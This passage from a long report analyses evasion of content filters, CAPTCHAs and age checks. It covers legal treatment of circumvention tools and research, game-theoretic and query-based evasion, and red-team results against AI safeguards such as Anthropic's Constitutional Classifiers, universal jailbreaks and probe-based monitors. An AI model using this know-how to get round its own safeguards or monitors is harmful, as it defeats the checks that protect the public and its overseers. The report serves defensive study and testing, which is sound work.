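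Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, makes section 3A less alarming. Prosecutors should consider whether a program was developed solely for crime, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, and how it was distributed, for example to a vetted list of security professionals or openly to anyone. The last factor favours sharing a solver privately with the CAPTCHA's vendor.

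A CAPTCHA solver might fall outside section 3A, because the offence depends on another computer crime and it isn't obvious that opening a free email account with a bot is one. The link to another crime is much clearer if someone uses the solver to try thousands of stolen passwords on other people's accounts.

The Budapest Convention is a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires member countries to criminalise making or supplying a program designed primarily for illegal access or interference, if the maker or supplier acts "without right" and intends someone to commit such an offence with it. Countries can opt out of much of this requirement. The article states that it doesn't impose liability for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

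The treaty covers tools made "primarily" for crime, a compromise that its drafters expected to exclude most dual-use tools. They rejected covering only tools made exclusively for crime because they thought prosecutors would find that too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal could use.

| Law | What it covers | What separates testing from crime |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 (US) | Using or supplying tools to reach copyrighted works | For tools, their design, other commercial uses and marketing |
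| BOTS Act (US) | Getting past ticket sellers' controls | Research to improve computer security |
| Section 3A (UK) | Making, supplying or obtaining tools for computer crime | The person's intent, or a supplier's belief about likely use |
| Article 6 (Budapest Convention) | Making or supplying tools primarily for computer crime | The tool's main purpose and the person's intent |

A CAPTCHA solver's design is a poor guide to whether a tester or a spammer wrote it, because both would build it to defeat CAPTCHAs. Intent distinguishes the two better but is harder to prove. How someone distributes a solver is useful evidence of intent because outsiders can observe it. A researcher who gives a solver to one vendor has behaved differently from someone who uses the same code to sell solutions by the thousand.

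### Can a website explain how to get past an age check?

Britain's Online Safety Act puts duties on services, not on the children who use them. Ofcom has fined AVS Group £1 million under the act. It also advises services that need highly effective age checks not to host or permit content that encourages children to get round those checks. For example, a pornography site shouldn't recommend a VPN to British visitors. The guidance doesn't make it a crime for anyone to use a VPN or write about one.

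Ofcom's wording concerns encouragement, so it shouldn't prevent a platform from hosting a news story or a study that reports how often checks fail. But a platform has to apply the guidance to so many posts that it will probably use a content filter. Such filters often block posts that condemn hate, and they could also block a parent's warning about a method children are using, or ordinary advice about VPNs and privacy.

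At least one US state directly restricts instructions for getting past age checks. Utah's Senate Bill 73, passed in 2026, applies to commercial websites with a substantial amount of material that state law considers harmful to minors. These sites may not encourage or help visitors to use a VPN to get past age checks, including by telling them how.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that Utah is restricting truthful information about a lawful product. The First Amendment usually protects such speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that single out particular speakers and subjects. Adults use VPNs for work and privacy, so explaining how to use one is not teaching people to commit a crime.

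The state can reply that a website has a legal duty to check ages, and that coaching visitors to defeat its own check is part of breaking that duty. This argument is reasonable for a pornography site that puts VPN instructions on its blocked page, but much weaker for a neutral explanation of how VPNs work. Banning the instructions may also do little, because a teenager can find them almost anywhere else.

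The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether the law protects speech about how to get past age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages, but that case was only about the checks themselves.

American courts have been more willing to restrict the publication of working tools. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, or knowingly linking to it. The court accepted that code is speech, but held that the order targeted what the program could do, not any idea it expressed.

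That distinction is becoming harder to draw. Written instructions used to need a person to follow them, but an AI assistant can now carry them out. The plain-language prompt that Sivakorn and Gottlieb released for solving reCAPTCHA puzzles is readable English, but with a capable model it also works much like a program. A court applying the 2001 reasoning would have to decide whether its readability or its function mattered more.

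### How far do American protections for research go?

Section 1201 contains several exceptions for research, but they are narrow. The one for security testing covers people who examine a computer system for flaws in good faith, with the authorisation of its owner or operator. It protects a consultant whom a shop has hired to test its login page, but not a researcher whose request the shop has refused. Another exception, for encryption research, requires researchers to make a good-faith effort to get permission, but not to succeed. Few CAPTCHAs or age checks would fall under it, because they don't rely on encrypting a work.

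The Librarian of Congress can add exemptions every three years, on the recommendation of the US Copyright Office. A current exemption lets people circumvent access controls on software for good-faith security research if they lawfully acquired the device or have the system owner's authorisation, and if they take care to avoid harm. It could cover a researcher who buys an age-checking terminal and takes it apart at home. To test a website on someone else's server under this exemption, the researcher would need the owner's authorisation, because they haven't acquired the server.

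These exemptions, granted every three years, cover circumvention but not the supply of tools. A researcher may be free to break a protection and still face a claim for publishing the program that did it. Academic writing seems safer. Matthew Green, a computer scientist who challenged section 1201 in court, wanted to publish a book on security research with examples of code. In 2022 a federal appeals court noted that the government had conceded the book wouldn't break the law.

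In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a request to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI models. Supporters wanted to let researchers bypass protections on generative AI to study problems such as bias and harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the idea, but the head of the Copyright Office recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice.

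The main reason was that section 1201 didn't seem to be causing the suspended accounts and limits on model use that researchers had complained of. Those came from the companies' control over their own platforms. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed relies on a promise from the company, which could get an account reopened where an exemption from copyright law couldn't.

That refusal is less of a setback for researchers than it sounds, because it suggests that much AI testing doesn't involve circumvention. Someone who persuades a chatbot to write an insult has evaded its filter, but hasn't obviously gained access to a copyrighted work. Engelmayer's ruling makes this slightly less certain. If bot detection can be an access control, a researcher who disguises an automated test to get past an AI company's limits could face a circumvention claim. The company would still have to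 identify a copyrighted work that those limits protect.

The current exemptions run until October 2027. The Copyright Office reviews exemptions before each set expires, and researchers will have a better case if they can point to a study that section 1201 itself prevented.

The most useful protection for someone who tests a system without its owner's permission comes from a policy, not a statute. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. To qualify, researchers must aim solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it doesn't qualify.

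Under this policy, a researcher could, without first asking the app's owner, try to show that a dating app's age check accepts a photograph. Using a volunteer's picture and a test account, and reporting the result privately, would help show good faith. Opening 500 accounts would make good faith harder to argue. The policy may not cover a test of whether a filter wrongly blocks reclaimed slurs, because such blocking is unfair but not obviously a security flaw.

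The policy leaves large gaps. It applies only to federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still bring charges under state law. Companies can still sue, and a large company's lawyers may deter a university from defending a lawsuit it would probably win. The policy also doesn't change section 1201, and a later administration could withdraw it.

### What about tests that would themselves be crimes?

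British researchers have no general defence under the Computer Misuse Act for unauthorised testing in good faith. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. But even a broad defence of that kind wouldn't protect researchers who produce content that is illegal to create.

Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example, because a successful test would produce an illegal image and British law gives people who create one only a few narrow defences. Developers could test whether a model refused a request, but they could not safely check what it could produce when its safeguards failed.

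In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that allows ministers to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent. Authorised testers can examine a model before its release, while the developer can still change its training or add safeguards.

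The bill also created an offence for AI tools made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. It therefore treats a general image model that can be misused differently from one altered for that purpose. Authorisation separates testers from criminals more clearly than section 3A does, because a court can check whether a person was on the list without working out what that person believed.

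The disadvantage is that the government chooses the testers and may not include independent academics. That restriction is easy to defend for these images because each successful test creates something harmful, a leak would make the harm worse, and a few specialist organisations can do most of the work. The same system would be much harder to justify for CAPTCHAs or hate-speech filters, where a successful test usually produces nothing worse than an unwanted account or an offensive sentence.

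## Which defences hold up when the attacker adapts?

Few defences have kept out attackers who had the time and skill to study them. The better ones make each success so slow or expensive that most attackers give up, or the defender notices them before they do much harm. An operator can also ask for a credential, such as a digital ID, instead of guessing from a visitor's behaviour or appearance. Credentials are harder to fake, but people can lend or steal them, and some people can't get one.

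### Evasion as a game with costs

If a spammer disguises a message too heavily, it no longer sells anything. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) bases a theory of evasion on this limit, describing a game in which an attacker gains whenever a bad message passes but loses something with every change made to it. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and may lose far more by blocking a real email than by letting one spam message through.

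One filter adds up the evidence from each word and blocks a message if the total is above a threshold. The attacker looks for the set of changes that brings the total to the threshold or lower with the least effort, and makes them only if getting the message through is worth more than that effort. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold, and each change removes 1.5 points and takes one unit of effort. The attacker needs four changes, so will make them only if getting the message through is worth more than four units.

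The owner can respond by working out what the attacker would do. If *A*(*x*) is the attacker's best version of a spam message *x*, the chance that a spammer ends up sending a particular message *y* is

P(*y* | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *y*.

The improved filter compares how often spammers would send *y* as disguised spam with how often honest people send *y*. A message can therefore look suspicious because it is exactly what disguised spam would look like.

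Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and an improved one on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before anyone had altered them, and all 481 once the attacker could add up to 20 words to each. The improved filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the improved filter missed 164 messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

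These results are close to a best case for the defender, because the filter's owner knew the attacker's costs and method, while the attacker didn't know that the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, with an attacker who could only add words, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The filter came to treat words that had helped the attacker in one round as suspicious in the next, so the attacker stopped using them. After more retraining, the filter treated them as harmless again. A company that retrains only on last month's attacks could fall into the same cycle, which is a good reason to keep old attacks in the training data.

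### How many tries does an attacker need?

Attackers rarely have the full knowledge of a filter that Dalvi and colleagues assumed, but they can submit messages and see which ones it blocks. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many such queries an attacker would need to find a way past the filter that requires little change to the message.

They studied linear filters, which add up weighted evidence in the way just described, and proved that the number of queries an attacker needs grows only moderately with the number of features. If every feature is either present or absent and every change counts equally, the attacker can always find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can do this without reconstructing the filter. Reconstructing it can be much harder, because no known efficient method can always tell whether a particular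 feature matters at all.

Lowd and Meek tested their method on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the attacker tried. More than half of the disguises they found changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. The method failed to start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

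Those query counts are probably too high to use as a safety margin. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to minimise queries, and they aimed for a nearly optimal disguise. An attacker who will accept any disguise that works may need far fewer queries, and the recent techniques that NIST describes typically need under 1,000.

Query limits slow this kind of search. If a service allows 100 tries per account per day, an attacker who needs 9,000 tries would take 90 days with one account, or one day with 90 accounts. If accounts cost 5 cents each, 90 of them would cost $4.50. So a limit per account gives little protection unless new accounts are hard to get.

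Giving attackers less feedback also slows the search, but only where the operator controls what they can see. In Lowd and Meek's scenario, the spammer has an account behind the target filter and can see which messages arrive, so the filter's owner can't hide the results. Secrecy also hurts honest users, because someone whose post disappears without explanation can't easily correct it or appeal.

### When does an attack stop paying?

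Suppose each pass is worth 1 cent to an attacker, each try costs 0.2 cents and 60% of tries succeed. The average cost of a pass is the cost per try divided by the success rate, or 0.2 ÷ 0.6, which is about 0.33 cents. The attacker therefore makes a profit of about 0.67 cents on each pass.

To make the attack unprofitable, the defender has to raise the cost of a pass above 1 cent. At 0.2 cents per try, the success rate must fall below 20%. If the success rate stays at 60%, each try must cost more than 0.6 cents. Smaller changes to both can also be enough, since halving the success rate to 30% and doubling the cost per try to 0.4 cents would raise the cost of a pass to 1.33 cents.

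The target depends heavily on how much a pass is worth to the attacker. The table starts again from 0.2 cents per try and 60% success, and uses the earlier examples of a spammer who earns $1 per 1,000 posts and a reseller who makes $20 per ticket.

| Value of one pass | Success rate must fall below | Or each try must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents (a spam post) | Already unprofitable | Already unprofitable |
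| 1 cent | 20% | 0.6 cents |
| 10 cents | 2% | 6 cents |
| $20 (a resold ticket) | 0.01% | $12 |

No CAPTCHA comes close to stopping all but one in 10,000 of an attacker's tries while still letting people through. A ticket seller would do better to make each success worth less to the attacker, for example by limiting how many tickets one buyer can get or making tickets hard to resell.

Attackers also have to pay to develop a method before they can use it. Suppose a new evasion costs $50 to develop and then earns 0.67 cents per pass. The attacker needs about 7,500 passes to recover the $50. If the defender blocks the method before then, the attacker loses money, even though the method worked well. Blocking new methods quickly can therefore matter as much as keeping their success rate low.

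This calculation applies best to people who attack in bulk for money. A 15-year-old trying to open one website doesn't calculate returns, and someone looking for help with a weapon might need only one success. For these attackers, it is more useful to know how many hours of skilled work a success takes and whether anyone would notice the attempts.

### Why must testers know the defence?

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defences were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier get them wrong. All thirteen had recently appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and their inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

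"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" found that some attack strategies worked on several of the thirteen defences it tested, but none would have worked on all of them. It concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. Testing by someone other than the defence's inventor also helps, because the inventor has little to gain from breaking it and may miss the same weakness in testing that they missed in design.

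Later adaptive tests still broke language-model safeguards, but doing so became harder. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. It also found that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

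The 40-fold increase raised the time needed to break the model from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government. That would deter someone who is merely curious, but not a determined group. Reporting only that both models were broken would have hidden a real improvement, while reporting only the 40-fold increase would have made the newer model sound safer than it was.

### How did Anthropic's filter change under attack?

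Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented case of a company paying people to attack its filter and then rebuilding it. The classifiers check requests to a Claude model, and its replies, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses Claude to turn a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and block, into many artificial examples, then trains the classifiers on them. It can therefore adapt the filter to a new attack by changing the rules and generating more examples.

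Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that held up against 183 people, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it over two months. They could win up to $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

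Anthropic built a cheaper version and tested it on 10,000 artificially generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Claude's refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test because the attackers could adapt. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000 and judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

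Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a live service. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although it could have updated the filter in response to suspicious activity. Both points fit the theory, since the attackers had plenty of feedback and a fixed target. But a real attacker might have much longer than a week.

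*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to a design that used separate classifiers for the request and the reply. Some replies looked harmless unless read alongside the request, so the researchers tried a single classifier for the whole exchange. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that uses little compute to select which exchanges need a closer look.

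In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a tiny classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses work the model has already done. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores. Since a flag from the probe only triggers a second check, the probe can raise many false alarms without blocking anyone.

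In the table, a serious failure means that an attack got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as complete as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Test queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | Real traffic blocked | Computing cost compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
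| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The evidence for a large fall in compute is convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The system blocked one in 2,000 real queries. Some of the blocked queries were presumably harmful, so its rate of false rejects should be slightly lower.

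Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design blocked only 0.073% of traffic in the new comparison, and from that baseline the drop is a little under a third. The two-stage system without a probe blocked even less.

The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks because it rests on a single failure. If it were no better than the older design, testers would have found about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 queries on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

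Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. This result calls for caution because, according to a footnote in the paper, the reward programme had also found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Two successful attacks on the older design also made Claude Opus 4 worse at answering difficult science questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Disguising a spam message can similarly weaken its sales pitch. However, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that do less damage to the model's answers.

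Anthropic's later filters show that fixing a weakness can make a filter flag more harmless requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that covered hacking and most of biology as well as weapons. Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way past the hacking safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it retrained the filter anyway. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new version blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

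The biology filter, by contrast, became less restrictive. At launch it blocked almost all questions about biology, because Anthropic chose to release with a crude filter rather than delay. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company then rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of affected requests by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish how many harmful requests got through before and after the change.

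Fable 5's filters also made false rejects less disruptive for users. When a filter flagged a request, a less capable Claude model answered it and the user received a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. That is still far more often than the weapons filter's one query in 2,000, even allowing for sessions that contain many queries. A strict filter bothers many more people when it covers whole professions than when its target is narrow.

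### What do other measures add?

Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to stop every jailbreak. For Fable 5, the company says it aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before they are widely used. This requires measures beyond a classifier, which other operators can also use.

| Measure | What it stops best | What still gets through | Main cost |
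|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on known evasions | Repeats and close variations | New methods | More false rejects, unless the training includes harmless look-alikes |
| Layered checks | Attacks that fool only one check | Attacks that fool every check | Computing, and more false rejects if any check can block alone |
| Limits on tries and accounts | Long searches and bulk abuse | A single success, or an attacker with many accounts | Trouble for people who share a connection, and some tracking of visitors |
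| Human review | Doubtful cases and new patterns | Anything that nobody sends for review | Wages, delay and loss of privacy |

Retraining is the most direct response to an evasion, but it can make a filter stricter overall, as it did in one round of *Learning from the Worst*. It also takes time. Lowd and Meek left open whether an attacker's knowledge of the current filter would still be useful after retraining. If most of it is, frequent retraining adds little to the attacker's work.

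Layered defences help most when they fail in different ways. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both checks miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores differed more from a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores differed from each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore worked better than combining two classifiers, and used less computation.

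How an operator combines the checks also affects honest users. Suppose two independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts and miss 10% of attacks. If either can block a post alone, together they wrongly block about 2% of harmless posts and miss 1% of attacks. If both must agree, they wrongly block only 0.01% of harmless posts but miss 19% of attacks. A two-stage system is a compromise, but its first stage has to be very sensitive because the second stage checks only the posts that the first one flags.

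Each layer can also deal with a different kind of attack. Age checks do this by combining a challenge age with liveness detection, and *COGNITION* recommends the same approach for CAPTCHAs.

Limits on attempts and accounts slow down the search for an evasion, then restrict how often the attacker can use it before someone notices. But the methods used to recognise a returning attacker can also affect honest visitors. A limit per network address can lock out a whole school because of one pupil, and a limit per device or person requires the service to keep some record of who has visited.

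Human reviewers can understand context that a classifier misses, such as whether a post quotes abuse in order to condemn it, but they are too slow to check everything. In the example from the first section, a filter blocked 10,890 of a million posts, and 9,990 of those were harmless. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the blocked posts would take about 91 hours, while reviewing all million would take more than 8,300. Reviewers who saw only the blocked posts could restore most of the harmless ones, but they would not see the 100 abusive posts that the filter missed. To find some of those, they would also need to see posts that scored just below the threshold.

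Some attacks show up only across many requests, so Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it uses the data only for safety, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after the 30 days in almost all cases. Customers must still accept a month-long record of their work, though some would have preferred none.

Anthropic says it also looks for attacks outside its own systems by offering rewards for universal jailbreaks and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks and stolen logins. This seems worthwhile because an attacker can quickly recover the cost of developing an evasion by selling it, and advertising it gives the defender a chance to find it.

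### Can a credential replace the guess?

Sometimes no classifier could make the right decision, because the input doesn't contain the necessary information. A professional tester and a criminal may send an AI model the same request for help in breaking into a network. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It therefore expects Fable 5 to block such requests until the company has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A credential could establish who the user is and what they are authorised to do.

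Several kinds of credential could replace or support the classifiers behind CAPTCHAs and age checks. They prove quite different things.

| Credential | What it proves | How people could abuse it | Who might lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous device token | A trusted issuer has approved this device | Buying or hijacking many devices | People with old or unusual devices |
| Signed identity for an AI agent | Which operator runs the agent | Stealing the signing key, or pretending to be a person instead | Small or independent developers |
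| Proof of personhood | The holder is a person who has enrolled only once | Renting or stealing other people's credentials | People who can't or won't enrol |
| Reusable age credential | The holder is over a certain age | Borrowing an adult's device or credential | Adults without the right ID or device |

An anonymous device token lets a visitor show a website that their phone is genuine without solving a puzzle. An issuer, such as the device's manufacturer, checks the phone and signs a token without seeing its final contents. The website can confirm the signature, but neither the site nor the issuer can link the token to the occasion when the issuer signed it.

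The token doesn't show whether a person is using the phone, so its value as a defence depends on how many tokens each phone gets. If a $50 phone lasts a year and receives 100 tokens a day, each token costs an attacker about 0.14 cents, less than the 0.33 cents per pass in the earlier example. At ten tokens a day, each costs about 1.4 cents, enough to stop an attack that earns 1 cent per pass. But an honest person who visits more than ten protected sites a day would then need another way to get access.

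Signed identities are for AI agents whose operators don't need to disguise them. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature using a published key. The site's owner can then decide which operators' bots to admit and what they may do, instead of guessing whether a visitor is a bot. This would help someone whose agent is blocked by a music site's anti-bot check, if the owner is willing to allow agents at all.

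A signature shows who is responsible for an agent but doesn't show whether the agent will behave well. A dishonest operator can also leave out the signature and imitate a human visitor, so the site still needs to check unsigned visitors. If large sites admit only agents from a few well-known companies, a student who has built a harmless agent may have no way to get it accepted.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each person exactly one credential. Some compare a scan of the person's face or eyes with scans of people already enrolled, while others rely on government documents or on members vouching for one another. These schemes mainly help against bulk abuse. A reseller who wants 500 accounts would need 500 people's credentials, whereas 500 CAPTCHA solutions would cost at most about $2.50 at the prices Ousat and colleagues found.

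People who solve CAPTCHAs for a living might also rent out their credentials. If each rental cost $5, 500 accounts would cost $2,500. That would stop most spam, but a reseller who makes $20 on each ticket could still afford it. A service could discourage rentals by permanently banning any misused credential. The ban would fall on the credential's owner, who may have rented it out for $5 or had it stolen, and who couldn't simply get another.

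Of the four, reusable age credentials are the most developed in law and policy. A user loads an official ID onto a phone once and can then prove to many sites that they are over 18. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says these digital IDs have high baseline accuracy and avoid the many false rejections that face estimates produce near the age limit. But in February 2026 it noted that most jurisdictions didn't yet have devices that could enrol an ID this way.

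An ordinary digital ID can hide the user's name from a website, but the issuer may be able to help link the user's visits, and websites may be able to link them without the issuer if the user presents the same credential twice. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by cryptographically proving a statement, such as "the holder is over 18", without revealing anything else. The institute finds that digital IDs with such proofs reveal only whether the user is old enough.

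The cryptography doesn't stop an adult from lending the credential. The institute gives digital IDs the same rating for resistance to circumvention with or without zero-knowledge proofs, because an adult can enrol their own ID on a child's phone or hand over an unlocked one. Privacy can even make lending harder to detect, since 200 teenagers sharing a credential can't easily be noticed if nobody can connect two uses of it. Designers can limit how often a credential works in a day, but a parent helping one child would stay well within that limit.

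More frequent age checks would make a borrowed credential less useful, because the adult it belongs to would have to be available every time. For the most harmful material, German law already requires providers to combine reliable identification with secure authentication at each visit, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026). Lueks and colleagues also point out that another German law requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where feasible, which may conflict with age checks that depend on a verified account.

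Under European Commission guidelines, an age check should be accurate, reliable and robust against circumvention, but also non-discriminatory and as unintrusive as possible. If several methods work about equally well, a service must choose the least intrusive. That favours a zero-knowledge credential, at least for people who have one, over uploading a passport to every site.

Making a credential more secure tends to exclude more people. Requiring a trusted device, one whose software the user can't easily alter, makes it harder to feed false data to an age check. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute says this requirement greatly reduces the number of people who can use the check. It would shut out some people with older phones and people who use a public library's computer.

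Credentials also give the issuer new power, because withdrawing one could lock someone out of hundreds of websites, whereas a single website's misjudgement affects access only to that site. If a criminal steals the issuer's signing key, every site that trusts the issuer will accept credentials forged with it. Lueks and colleagues list reliance on large platforms as a possible side effect of age checks. A website could reduce its dependence on any one issuer by accepting several, but its security would then depend on the most careless of them.

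A fair service would offer another way in to people without a credential, but attackers can use it too. If a ticket site accepts either a proof of personhood or a picture puzzle, resellers will choose the puzzle and the credential won't stop them. The site could let visitors without a credential buy one ticket instead of four, or hold their orders for review. That would leave honest buyers with some access while making the easier route less profitable for resellers.
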